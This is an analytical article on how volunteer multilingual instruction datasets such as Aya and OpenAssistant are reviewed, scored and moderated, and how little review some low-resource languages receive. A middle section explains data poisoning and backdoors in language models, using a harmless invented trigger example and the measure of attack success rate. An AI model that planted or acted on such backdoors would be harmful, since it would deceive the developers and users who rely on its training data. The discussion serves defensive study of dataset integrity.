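# Quality Control and Poisoning Risk in Volunteer-Built Multilingual Instruction Datasets

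## What volunteer-built multilingual instruction data is

An instruction dataset is a collection of prompts paired with good answers, which developers use to train a language model to follow requests. Several cover dozens of languages, and volunteers write much of the original material in languages that have little digital text. The people who run such a project have to decide which entries to keep, often in languages that none of them can read. Some bad entries only make the model worse, but others could come from someone who wants to change how it behaves.

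### Instruction tuning and the dominance of English

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. At that stage it continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on pairs of requests and answers, called prompts and completions. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample pair in Portuguese whose prompt asks for the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia. The completion names Salvador, gives 1549 as its founding date and adds a few lines on its colonial architecture.

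Training shows the model the prompt and adjusts its parameters so that the completion becomes more probable. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, tuned a 13-billion-parameter model by minimising an average of this form:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ −log p(yᵢₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₍<ₜ₎)

Here xᵢ is the prompt of entry i, yᵢₜ is the t-th token of its completion, Tᵢ is the completion's length and N is the number of entries. The inner average is over the tokens of one entry, so a one-line answer counts as much as a full page. Training moves the model towards whatever the contributor wrote, whether or not it is true.

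Most of the available pairs are in English. Üstün and colleagues cite a 2023 count in which 73% of popular instruction datasets were primarily English. The people who make these datasets come from a few countries and have a harder time reaching fluent writers of other languages. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) still describes this stage of training as predominantly English-centric. It reports from 220 training runs that English-only data frequently gave worse results than a mix of languages.

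The shortage is worst for low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few language-technology datasets. Singh and colleagues classify Telugu as low-resource, even though tens of millions of people speak it. *BYOL* (2026) reports that the Aya Dataset contains 688 human-written pairs in Chichewa, a language of southern Africa, and that Chichewa has no large human-curated instruction dataset of its own.

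### Three ways of making data for other languages

The slowest way to build instruction data is to have people write it. In *Palm*, Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues (2025) describe a year-long community project in which 44 native speakers of Arabic produced 17,411 instruction-response pairs, about 400 per person. The text draws on the speakers' own lives, including proverbs, local festivals and the food of a particular country. *Palm* notes that earlier Arabic models such as JAIS and AceGPT relied mostly on machine-generated or machine-translated instructions with little connection to Arab culture.

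Templates take much less work. If a researcher has a file of news articles with their headlines, a template can put "Write a headline for this article" in front of each article and use the existing headline as the completion, so one line of human writing converts the whole file. xP3, an earlier multilingual collection, contains 81 million entries in 46 languages made this way, though with the instructions in English only. A fault in a template recurs in every entry made from it, but a reviewer can also judge thousands of entries by reading one template. Üstün and colleagues had at least two people inspect each template in an extended version of xP3, and removed 50.2% of the English templates and 35.9% of the multilingual ones for empty or very short answers, near-duplication or bad grammar.

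The third way is to run English pairs through machine translation. Bactrian-X, a collection of 3.4 million pairs in 52 languages, came largely from Google Translate. Translation quality varies widely by language. The open translation model that Singh and colleagues used scored between 10.9 and 69.6 for translations out of English on ChrF++, a standard measure of overlap with human reference translations that runs from 0 to 100. After looking at the results, they dropped two of its outputs, Standard Arabic in Latin script and Minangkabau in Arabic script. Subtler errors survive, as in an English prompt that asks whether "bleak" or "weary" is a species of fish. The Spanish translation gives the options as "discouraged or tired", neither of which is a fish.

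In practice people combine these methods. For *Pragyaan* (2025), a language model translated English pairs into Indian languages, and human annotators then corrected and adapted them. For *InstructLR*, Keita, Diarra and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate pairs in three West African languages, Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde, and checked the pairs with automatic filters and human validators. They added these checks because translated and machine-generated text in such languages often lacks fluency or even consistent spelling.

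### Aya, OpenAssistant and their successors

The Aya Dataset, built by volunteers, was the largest human-written and human-edited multilingual instruction dataset when it was released in 2024. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company Cohere, ran Aya as a year-long open project across 2023 and 2024 to collect instructions from fluent speakers, whether or not they knew anything about AI. Singh and colleagues count 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, who together produced 204,114 instruction-response pairs in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. Of these pairs, 138,844 are new writing and 65,270 are re-annotations, which are existing entries that a contributor edited. The number of entries in each language depended more on the volunteers' energy and circumstances than on how many people speak it. Malagasy has the most entries, 14,597, and Kurdish the fewest, 79. Work on Burmese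 began with 35 motivated volunteers and stopped suddenly when civil war forced them to withdraw.

Along with the human-written Aya Dataset, the project released the Aya Collection, which has 513 million entries in 114 languages. It was made by applying templates to 44 existing datasets and translating 19. The similar names cause confusion, but only the smaller Aya Dataset consists entirely of entries that a person wrote or edited.

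OpenAssistant came slightly earlier and had a different purpose. Its organisers wanted to give researchers outside a few large companies the kind of human conversation data those companies use to train their assistants. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 13,500 volunteers and 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The messages form trees, in which one person writes an opening prompt, others reply to it, and each reply can branch again. Five European languages account for over 83% of the messages. English and Spanish are the most common, Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised the project. OpenAssistant therefore offers little evidence about low-resource languages, but it is a useful record of what happens when thousands of strangers can submit text to a training set.

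| Dataset | Size | Languages | Share in English | How people made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xP3 | 81 million entries | 46 | 39% | Templates |
| Bactrian-X | 3.4 million entries | 52 | 2% | Machine translation and model-written answers |
| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages | 35 | 42.8% | Volunteers' writing, with some synthetic messages |
| Aya Dataset | 204,114 entries | 65 | 2% | Volunteers' writing and editing |
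| Aya Collection | 513 million entries | 114 | 3.5% | Templates and machine translation |

Community work continued in 2025 and 2026, mostly in smaller groups. The Palm team covered all 22 Arab countries, with local members in 15 of them. *Alexandria* (2026) describes a six-month effort by 55 people from 13 Arab countries, who translated English conversations into their own dialects. FilBench, a Philippine language-technology project, planned to start work in mid-2026 on instruction data in four to six Philippine languages.

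Other projects take outside contributions but collect different material. The Open Language Data Initiative invites language communities to add to shared datasets, chiefly for translation, and WMT (2026), a machine-translation conference, ran a shared task for it. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) gathered child-oriented text in 45 languages and accepts additions from other researchers, but its text is for the first stage of training. Palm and Alexandria relied on organised teams with known members, while Aya and OpenAssistant let the public sign up. Known teams are easier to train and hold accountable, but they cover far fewer languages.

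### How the data reaches models

The Aya and OpenAssistant organisers published their data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, under licences that allow anyone to reuse it. Some projects openly aim to influence other people's models. In FilBench's *uy pilipinst* (2025), the project's organiser reasons that most model providers train on open datasets, so volunteers who contribute a good one can "indirectly influence their development pipelines". A malicious contributor could influence models in the same way.

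Other collections copy entries from the original release or use them to generate new data. *ReSURE* (2025) lists M2Lingual, a set of 182,000 conversations in 70 languages generated with a language model from Aya entries. *VFA* (2026) reports a multilingual training set of 100,000 entries, taken in default order from a repackaged collection on Hugging Face, and describes the Aya Dataset as one of the sources. If Aya's organisers deleted a faulty entry, any copies of it or data generated from it in such collections would remain unchanged.

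Third parties then fine-tune models on the result. The makers of the small European model in *MiniLingua* (2025) used Aya and Bactrian-X, and *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) lists the Aya Collection in a training mix from September 2026. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a well-documented case. The fine-tuning mix for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had about 2.27 million prompts, including 98,597 from Aya and 6,800 from OpenAssistant. In a trial, adding Aya to a base mix raised the average benchmark score from 39.2 to 41.9. The developers kept only the volunteers' prompts and had another model write new answers, which would have removed any wrong answers from contributors. Other users keep the answers. The developers in *BYOL* fine-tuned on Aya's 688 Chichewa pairs and also translated Aya entries from five European languages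 into Chichewa and Māori. A fault in a French entry can therefore reach languages in which no Aya reviewer saw it.

Raw counts understate the influence of volunteer data, because developers often repeat it during training. Üstün and colleagues had about 199,500 usable entries from the Aya Dataset, less than 1% of their training budget of 25 million samples. They tested three mixes that repeated entries to raise this share to 10%, 20% and 25%. Each entry appears about a dozen times in the 10% mix and about 31 times in the 25% mix. Developers repeat this data because they trust human writing more than templates or translations, but doing so repeats untrustworthy entries just as often.

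### Honest error, low effort and poisoning

An entry in Sindhi might give the wrong date for a festival. The contributor may have misremembered the date, pasted in a chatbot's answer without reading it, or deliberately written one of forty entries that make the same false claim. An organiser who reads no Sindhi cannot spot the mistake. A Sindhi reader can, but usually cannot tell the cause from one entry.

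Well-meaning volunteers can make mistakes that affect many entries. Singh and colleagues found that one contributor, with 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, had misunderstood the format and used a passage of text as the prompt and its continuation as the completion, without including an instruction. Adding one such as "complete this extract" would have repaired the entries, and a short conversation with the contributor early on might have prevented the problem. Some volunteers may also have filed entries under the wrong language, and the Aya platform had no function for changing the label afterwards.

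Low effort has a different cause. Both projects awarded points and published leaderboards, which give people a motive to submit a lot quickly, and pasting in machine output is the fastest way to do that. Kilcher and colleagues write that they worked hard to prevent copied responses but that some users may still have entered data by automated means. Machine output may be serviceable in English, but in Zarma or Fulfulde it is more likely to be the broken text that Keita and colleagues set out to avoid, and only a reader of the language would notice.

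Data poisoning is the deliberate addition of training examples meant to change a model's behaviour. Singh and colleagues considered this possibility and judged the risk of unsafe submissions relatively low because other volunteers reviewed so many of the entries, though they conceded that there is "no guarantee that every entry was audited". They also report that nobody flagged hateful or offensive text in eight months of collection. This is stronger evidence against abuse, which readers recognise on sight, than against poisoning, because a poisoned entry can be polite, fluent and even factually correct. Volunteers also can't flag an entry that they haven't read.

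The remedy for a bad entry depends on its cause. Better guidance helps contributors who are trying to do well, and spot checks with consequences discourage those who are cutting corners. A poisoner can use the same guidance to learn what reviewers reject and then submit entries that pass.

The hardest form of poisoning to notice installs a backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. As a harmless example, suppose someone contributes cooking questions that all mention the same invented village, each answered with a good recipe that ends with a remark about the weather. A model trained on enough of these may answer ordinary cooking questions normally and add the weather remark only when the trigger, the village's name, appears.

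Researchers measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's intended behaviour. If 200 test questions mention the village and 150 of the answers end with a remark about the weather, the rate is 75%. To interpret this figure, researchers also need to ask the same questions without the village, which should almost never produce the remark. Developers who test only ordinary questions would see a normal model. A reviewer who read one of the contributed recipes would find no false statement, only a slightly odd last line, and would have to read several of the entries together to notice the pattern.

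## How contributions are reviewed and scored

No organising team can read everything that arrives in dozens of languages, so Aya and OpenAssistant both had volunteers check one another's work. In OpenAssistant, bad reviews could keep a message out of the recommended training file. In Aya, they lowered the contributor's leaderboard score, but the organisers still published the entry.

### An entry's path through Aya

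Suppose a contributor writes the Portuguese pair about the capital of Bahia but gives Salvador's founding date as 1594 instead of 1549. On the Aya platform, this new pair is an original annotation. Singh and colleagues told contributors that a good original annotation has a prompt with a clear instruction and a completion that answers it correctly in full, coherent sentences. Both must be free of spelling and grammar mistakes and not written by a language model.

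The pair then enters a pool where other Portuguese speakers can judge and edit it. A second contributor votes thumbs up or thumbs down. If the pair already meets the criteria, they vote it up. Otherwise they can rewrite the prompt, the completion or both, which produces a re-annotation. The guidelines encouraged editors to add detail and context to completions, because many existing ones were a single word.

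A third contributor reviews the edit. The platform displays the old and new versions together with the editor's name, and the reviewer rates the new text from 1 to 5. A 1 means much worse than the original, a 3 means no noticeable difference and a 5 means much better. If the rating is below 5, the reviewer can change the text further, and a comment box lets them explain their choice.

This scale measures improvement, not accuracy. If the second contributor adds two good sentences about Salvador's architecture but misses the incorrect date, the third may still reasonably give the edit a 5. An editor who fixes one word in an excellent entry may get a 3. Showing the editor's name could also inflate ratings, especially in a small language community where the reviewer may know the editor.

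The review pool mixed volunteers' original entries with a large amount of imported text. To show newcomers what instruction data looks like and to collect human ratings of widely used datasets, the organisers took 100 random examples per language from each of a set of public datasets and machine-translated them. Contributors therefore had about a million pairs to review at the start, which left them less time for other volunteers' submissions. Even so, 43,641 of the 65,270 published edits were to volunteers' original entries. That equals 31% of the number of originals, but the share of originals with a published edit must be lower if some were edited more than once. Other originals received a vote but no edit.

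### The find-fix-verify pattern

Aya's organisers modelled these steps on find-fix-verify, a pattern that Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented for dividing editing work among many people. In an introduction to their paper, Kittur (2015) notes that crowds using the pattern produced good text even though individual workers made many errors.

Bernstein and colleagues developed Find-Fix-Verify for Soylent, a Microsoft Word add-in that sent a user's paragraphs to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to shorten or proofread. They found that roughly 30% of workers' output on open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did as little as possible, such as one who corrected a single misspelled word in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much. When asked to reword a phrase, one worker inserted a string of about ten synonyms, which made the sentence ungrammatical.

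Soylent split editing between groups of workers. In the "find" stage, about ten workers each marked at least one passage that needed attention, and the software kept the passages that at least 20% of them had marked. In the "fix" stage, three to five workers each rewrote such a passage. In the "verify" stage, three to five workers voted on the rewrites, and the software barred anyone who had written a rewrite for that paragraph from voting. Bernstein and colleagues tested the proofreading version on five texts, and workers found 33 of the 49 errors. Of the 62 corrections they suggested, 28 were ungrammatical, but the vote picked a correct replacement for 29 of the 33 errors.

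Aya kept Soylent's order of stages but used far fewer people and merged two of the stages, so that one person both finds a problem and fixes it. Bernstein and colleagues had separated these jobs because lazy workers who can choose what to fix will choose the easiest error. An Aya editor can likewise correct a spelling mistake and leave a wrong date alone. In the last stage, a low rating in Aya did not remove anything, whereas Soylent discarded any rewrite that failed the vote.

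### What Aya published

Singh and colleagues applied three release rules. They included every original annotation. They included an edit only if the Levenshtein distance between the old and new text, summed over the prompt and the completion, was at least five. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They included a language only if it had at least 50 contributions.

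None of these rules requires an entry to be reviewed, let alone favourably, so an original that every reader voted down is included on the same terms as one that every reader liked. The release contains every original along with any edited version, so a model trained on the whole dataset learns from both the mistake and the correction.

The five-character rule excludes near-duplicates, as the organisers intended, but it has a worse side effect: it can also exclude important corrections, many of which are short. Changing 1594 to 1549 is an edit distance of two. Changing "this plant is safe to eat" to "this plant is not safe to eat" is a distance of four, counting the space. In both cases the rules drop the corrected version and keep the wrong original, unless the editor also adds something longer, such as a friendly closing sentence. It is unclear how often this happened, but reviewers who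 made minimal, precise corrections would have had the least effect on the published data.

Singh and colleagues describe the 50-contribution threshold as a compromise between data quality and the limited number of people available for some languages. The threshold excludes languages with almost no data, but it does not ensure data quality in the languages it admits, since one person can write 50 entries in a few days.

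There is a reasonable case for publishing everything, because requiring approval would have removed the most data from the languages with the fewest reviewers, which the project most wanted to help. Where only one reviewer is active, it would also have given that person a veto. But the organisers could have published the votes alongside the entries and let users decide which entries to keep. The data card from Cohere For AI lists six fields for each entry: the prompt, the completion, the language, its code, whether the entry is an original or a re-annotation, and an identifier for the contributor. A developer can use the identifier to find a very prolific contributor or remove all of one person's work, but can't use these fields to remove the entries that reviewers disliked.

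### Language Ambassadors

Much of Aya's quality work took place outside the platform. During the project, 84 volunteers served as Language Ambassadors, each a native speaker of the language they represented. They recruited contributors, helped choose which existing datasets to include, and identified problems specific to their language. Six Regional Leads selected and supported the ambassadors. Some languages had several ambassadors and others had none.

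Ambassadors also ran weekly or fortnightly sessions where contributors wrote entries together, and these doubled as training for newcomers in distant time zones. At a separate weekly introduction, organisers showed new contributors good and bad entries and had them submit a few of their own during the session.

However, the release rules gave ambassadors no power to approve or reject entries. The arrangement also depended heavily on individuals. The ambassador for Armenian had to leave the project because of a conflict in Armenia. An ambassador's enthusiasms can also shape a dataset, and therefore what a model learns about a language. The Telugu ambassador told a Toronto newspaper that the team included as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as it could find, though Telugu speakers may well be glad of that.

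### The Aya Score

At first the leaderboard counted points for activity. A contributor earned two points for writing an original and up to three for a re-annotation, with one each for rating the existing pair, editing the prompt and editing the completion. Someone who judged a pair good and left it unchanged therefore earned a third of what an editor could. People who reached 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions received certificates and project clothing, and a bot on the project's chat server announced the ten most active contributors each day.

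Halfway through the project the organisers introduced the Aya Score, which takes reviews into account:

Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

The symbols all refer to one contributor:

- E is the number of re-annotations in which they edited prompts and completions.
- Q is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that reviewers gave their edits.
- C is the number of originals they submitted.
- T is the number of those originals that received a vote.
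- T₊ is the number that received a thumbs up.

The part before the plus sign gives points for editing. If a contributor's edits average 3 or lower, they earn no points, however many there are. At the maximum average of 5, each edit earns two points. Someone with 200 edits and an average of 4.5 gets 1.5 × 200 = 300 points.

The part after the plus sign rewards original writing. It multiplies the number of originals by the share of reviewed originals that got a thumbs up. The table shows the calculation for four contributors who made no edits, so only this part counts toward their scores.

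| Originals (C) | Originals with a vote (T) | Thumbs up (T₊) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

When every original has a vote, T equals C and the score is T₊, the number of approved originals. Rejected entries don't lower it, so a contributor with 500 of 1,000 entries approved ranks above one whose 400 entries all passed. The organisers published the rejected entries too; if they had discarded them, the score would have been a fair count of useful work. Subtracting rejections from approvals would have given these two contributors 0 and 400.

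The third contributor has the highest score, based on only ten votes, and reversing one of them would change the total by 100 points. For the fourth, the formula divides zero by zero, and the published definition gives no value for that case. Q is also undefined when nobody has rated a contributor's edits. The platform must have displayed something, perhaps a zero, but no default would contain information about quality. The only contributor in a language is always in this position.

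### What the votes measured

Singh and colleagues also used the thumbs votes to compare data sources. They calculated an approval ratio for each dataset by dividing its positive votes by all its votes, and kept the 40 datasets with at least 20 votes. Volunteers' original entries scored highest, with an average approval ratio of about 0.81. xP3, the collection made from templates, scored lowest at about 0.50, and every translated dataset scored above 0.5.

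These figures support the project's premise that fluent speakers prefer text written by other fluent speakers, but they are less precise than they look. For a dataset with only 20 votes and a ratio of 0.5, sampling error alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. The guidelines also favoured full sentences, so voters would have voted down short template answers even when they were correct. A ratio of 0.81 means that about one vote in five was negative. If reviewers cast one vote on each of the 138,844 originals in the published dataset, at the same rate, they would vote down about 26,000 of them.

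Longer entries tended to get better votes, but the correlation between an entry's combined length and its approval was weak (0.27). In a linear fit, length would explain about 7% of the variation in approval. Completions were on average 25% longer after editing, and volunteers' originals grew by 40%. After the organisers introduced the Aya Score, the number of submissions and the length of completions rose noticeably.

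Whether this made the data better depends on what the extra words were. For someone who wants a model that explains things, a paragraph is usually more useful than the one-word answers common in older datasets. Singh and colleagues say that longer completions are not necessarily of higher quality, but they still treat the correlation between length and approval as a reason to use longer prompts and completions. The correlation is poor evidence for this because the guidelines told contributors to write full sentences and editors to expand short answers, so reviewers who followed the instructions would have favoured length even if it added nothing. Length also varies by language. On average, Yoruba completions are about 26 times as long as their prompts, while Japanese completions are shorter than theirs. If speakers of some languages also vote more generously, pooling all languages will produce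 a correlation between length and approval that is unrelated to the quality of individual entries.

The rise after the score's introduction is equally hard to interpret because the organisers were urging people to turn short answers into paragraphs at the same time, contributors came and went throughout, and no comparison group carried on without the score. The change does suggest that volunteers respond to what a project asks for and displays, and Aya was asking for more text. A contributor who pads a wrong answer with fluent detail satisfies every incentive described so far. A better test would be to have speakers check a sample of short and long entries for factual errors without seeing any votes.

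### OpenAssistant's five steps

In OpenAssistant, reviews helped decide whether a conversation could continue. Contributors wrote both sides of each conversation tree, as the "prompter" or as the "assistant". Kilcher and colleagues divided the work into five kinds of task: writing an opening prompt, labelling prompts, replying in either role, labelling replies, and ranking the assistant's replies. A contributor could do one small task and leave, and someone else would continue the tree.

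Contributors wrote so many opening prompts that the organisers used a lottery to choose which ones would grow into conversations. Of the 66,497 conversation trees in the full release, 52,159 consist of a single prompt that was still waiting in this lottery. Several reviewers first checked each chosen prompt, and if they judged it to be spam or unsuitable, the tree ended there. Otherwise the platform handed out tasks for replies, labels and rankings until the tree reached its target size. The 10,968 trees that completed this process contain 92,365 messages.

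Reviewers first decided whether a message was spam, meaning unrelated text or trolling. They then marked any breach of the guidelines, such as the wrong language, personal information, hate speech or sexual content, and human moderators reviewed the marked messages. Reviewers could also rate the message on five-point scales for quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness. The platform always requested the full set of labels for opening prompts and assistant replies, but for only one in ten of the prompter's later messages. This was a sensible way to save effort, because Kilcher and colleagues trained their models to predict only the assistant's messages.

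The reported settings, which changed during the project, called for three reviews of each message and an acceptance threshold of 0.6. If the threshold applies to the share of favourable reviews, a message needs two out of three. The instructions to reviewers were also stricter about facts than Aya's. Reviewers were supposed to research whether a reply was accurate and skip the task if they couldn't establish that. Skipping is better than guessing, but it means that specialised answers are likely to wait longest for a decision.

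OpenAssistant also awarded points differently, holding back a large part of the reward for a reply until other people had judged it. A reply that others ranked highly earned more, and one they labelled as spam or voted down could lose points. A contributor who flooded the platform with mediocre text would therefore do worse than under the Aya Score.

### Combining several people's rankings

When a prompt had two or more assistant replies, the platform collected three rankings of them from volunteers. Volunteers had instructions to prioritize factual accuracy and helpfulness, and to rank a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct reply and above an incorrect one. They also had instructions not to rank by length, although the page for writing replies had a progress bar to encourage longer messages.

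People often disagree, so Kilcher and colleagues merged the rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, also called ranked pairs. The method first counts, for each pair of replies, how many people preferred one to the other. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, so each of these preferences has a strength of three. They prefer A to B by two to one.

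The method then accepts preferences from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. It accepts A over C and B over C first, then A over B. The weaker preference for B over A contradicts A over B, so the method skips it. The combined ranking is A, B, C.

With only three people ranking replies, their preferences can form a cycle that the method has no good way to break. If the rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majorities are equally strong, so the result depends on which one the software happens to take first. Under the reported settings, most prompts would have had at most two replies, in which case three voters always produce a majority and the method amounts to a simple vote.

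A ranking, like Aya's 1 to 5 scale for edits, compares answers, so the better of two wrong answers still comes first. OpenAssistant's designers added an option to mark all the replies as factually incorrect to account for this, but Aya's scale had no equivalent.

### Moderators and what they removed

OpenAssistant had human moderators who could delete a single message or everything a user had written. Contributors far outnumbered moderators, so the organisers built tools to direct the moderators' attention. The "Trollboard" listed the users whose messages had attracted the most negative labels, reports and down-votes. Moderators could then read everything a suspect had written, which made patterns easier to notice. The platform also automatically deleted any reply with more than four red flags. This was quick, but it would also allow five hostile accounts to remove a good reply.

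Text copied from ChatGPT was a particular concern. The organisers banned users they caught pasting it in, deleted those users' contributions, and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". A search for that English phrase would miss its equivalent in Hungarian.

To test the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, an automatic classifier of offensive text, on 74,781 messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. Reviewers or moderators had removed 3,422 of them (about 4.6%). The removed messages scored higher on average in all six of the classifier's categories. For sexually explicit content, the average score was 1.39% among removed messages and 0.18% among those that stayed. Kilcher and colleagues take this as a sign that moderation worked, and it probably did for offensive content in these five widely spoken languages. But even the removed messages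 had low average scores, so most were probably not offensive. They may have contained factual errors or bad grammar, or been replies to a message that someone else had deleted. The comparison doesn't show how many polite but wrong answers passed review.

OpenAssistant published removed messages in a separate spam file, and its data card lists wrong language tags, along with low quality, as a frequent reason for deletion. Kilcher and colleagues recommend the completed trees for most training. They also offer a file of all trees, including those that stopped because of low-quality messages and those that a moderator halted, so a developer who takes the largest file undoes part of the filtering. The developer can redo it with the information in the message records. The sample record on OpenAssistant's data card shows the number of reviews, their result, the message's rank and its labels.

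### How many readers each design needs

Soylent had access to a very large pool of English readers. Shortening one 272-word blog post took 158 workers and cost $4.57. Even at minimum settings, Soylent needed six people to find problems in a paragraph, three to fix each passage and three to verify the result.

OpenAssistant needs at least four people who read a language, one to write a message and three to review it, assuming that nobody reviews their own work. Under its reported settings, a tree of nine messages takes 27 reviews before anyone ranks a reply. That was manageable in English and Spanish. Three reviews for each of Aya's 14,597 Malagasy entries would total 43,791. Aya's 79 Kurdish entries would need only 237 reviews, but finding people to do them could be hard.

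Three people must work on an entry for it to go through every stage of Aya's pipeline, but it can reach the published dataset with only its author's involvement. The median language had 15 contributors over the whole project. The average contributor was active for only five days, so those 15 were rarely all present at once, and an entry could easily arrive after the people best able to judge it had left.

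The two designs therefore fail differently when reviewers are scarce. If a language has only two active volunteers, an OpenAssistant message can't collect three independent reviews, so its tree stalls and the recommended file contains nothing in that language. Aya publishes whatever the two volunteers wrote. Users can see that OpenAssistant's data is missing, but they can't tell from an Aya entry how many people, if any, reviewed it.

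## What review can catch when a language has few readers

An outsider judging how well a project checked a language would want to know the language's reviewer coverage, the share of entries that someone independent of the author has read and judged. Singh and colleagues do not report this figure for any of Aya's 65 languages. The number of people who worked on a language limits how high its coverage can be, and in some languages that limit is very low.

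### How few people wrote some languages

The median Aya language had 15 contributors. A few popular languages raised the mean to 24.75. English had 130 contributors, though 95 of them were writing in a second language. In 12 of the 65 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything. Zulu and Sindhi each had one person who did all the writing and editing.

Even 15 contributors may amount to three or four in practice. The project set no quotas, and Singh and colleagues report that relatively few people contributed most of the data, while many submitted only one or two entries. Other people have to review what the busiest contributor wrote. Suppose one person writes 1,900 entries in a language and a second writes 100. To cover the language fully, the second person would have to review 19 times as many entries as they wrote, and they have already shown that they have less time or interest.

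Short stays reduce the number further. If fifteen people each worked the average five days, spread evenly over about eight months of collection, one person would be at work roughly every third day. Real activity was less even, but a reviewer with a question about an entry would often have found that its author had left.

### What the released data shows about coverage

Singh and colleagues cite a high rate of review as a safeguard but don't state the rate. According to the data card in their paper, people checked samples of the dataset in a quality assessment phase after collection. The card gives no sample size, list of languages or results.

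The Hugging Face repository that Singh and colleagues maintain contains the entries, some demographic records and a description, but no file of votes or ratings. The entries don't identify their reviewers, and edited entries aren't linked to the text they replaced.

An analyst could still work out a lower bound on review coverage by matching each edited entry to the most similar original in the same language and comparing the two contributors' identifiers. If these differ, a second account must have read the original. This method would miss entries that reviewers approved without changes and corrections too small for the release rules, which together could be most of the reviews in a well-run language. Published edits to volunteers' originals equal only 31% of the number of originals, so the method could never show project-wide coverage above 31%, even if the true figure were close to 100%.

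The data card on Hugging Face could also mislead anyone attempting this. It defines re-annotations as human edits of automatically generated text, but by the paper's counts, two-thirds are edits to volunteers' writing. The demographic file would help a little because it records which languages contributors speak. But the answers are self-reported, and Singh and colleagues provide only 1,456 records for 2,007 contributors.

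Review coverage is clear for one small part of the project. Singh and colleagues paid annotators 30 Canadian dollars an hour to correct 200 machine-translated test prompts in each of six languages, with three or four people per language. One person edited each prompt, and a different person assessed the edit and could propose a new version. The project classes all six languages (Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish) as high-resource, so this is weak evidence about whether the same pay would have found a second reader of Sindhi.

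### The chance that a random check finds a bad entry

Suppose a language has N entries, k of them are bad, and a reviewer reads n entries chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad entry is

P = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance of picking all n entries from the N−k good ones, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of picking at least one bad one.

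Suppose a language has 2,000 entries and a reviewer reads 100 of them at random. If 50 of the 2,000 are bad, the probability P that the reviewer reads at least one bad entry is 0.926. If only five are bad, P falls to 0.23. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one of those five, the reviewer would have to read about 900 entries, nearly half the total.

This calculation assumes that a reader recognises every bad entry they see. If they recognise each with probability r, a given bad entry has to be in the sample (probability n/N) and then catch the reader's attention (probability r). The chance of catching at least one is then approximately

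P = 1 − (1 − rn/N)ᵏ

With r = 0.2 and 50 bad entries among 2,000, the probability of catching at least one in a sample of 100 falls from above 0.9 to about 0.40. The table gives other values for the same sample.

| Chance of recognising a bad entry (r) | 5 bad entries | 50 bad entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Reading more entries only partly makes up for a low r. With r = 0.2, a reviewer who read all 2,000 entries would still have a one-in-three chance of recognising none of the five bad ones. If there were 50 bad entries, the reviewer would almost certainly recognise some, but would miss 40 of them on average. The first discovery is useful mainly if someone then rechecks everything else from the same contributor.

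The formula also assumes random selection. In Aya's review pool, imported pairs far outnumbered volunteers' entries, so reviewers could do many reviews and still read few entries by other volunteers.

### What a reader recognises

For gibberish, r is close to 1. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited 205 single-language portions of five text collections gathered automatically from the web. Volunteers took about 100 random lines from each portion and marked each as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, for translated pairs, a wrong translation. Fifteen portions had no correct lines, and in 87 fewer than half the lines were usable. If half the entries in a language are broken, a reader will see one within the first few lines, so a sample of 100 is ample for faults this common.

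Many of these volunteers did not speak the language they were judging and relied on dictionaries and web searches. Kreutzer and colleagues tested how well this worked by comparing some of their labels with those of proficient speakers. The labels agreed 98% of the time on OSCAR, a collection of ordinary text, and 79% of the time on whether pairs were correct in CCAligned, a collection of translated pairs. Only about 29% of the pairs were correct in an average CCAligned language, so someone who marked every pair as wrong would have scored around 71%, only about 8 points lower than the volunteers.

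Agreement fell further when the volunteers had to say what kind of fault a pair had. In Yoruba it dropped from 72% on the yes-or-no question to 41% with six categories. More plausible text also took longer to check: a volunteer could dismiss 100 lines in the wrong language in under two minutes, but could need two hours for well-formed text in an unfamiliar language. An organiser who reads no Zulu can and should still check that the Zulu entries are not English or random characters, but judging whether the answers are right takes a Zulu speaker.

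Fluent speakers also miss some errors. The audit found an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom, paired with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both sentences were grammatical and, at the time, true, so a reader would notice the mismatch only by comparing them. Similarly, a reviewer will notice a false date in an otherwise good answer only if they know the correct date or look it up. At three minutes per entry, looking up the facts in 2,000 entries takes 100 hours.

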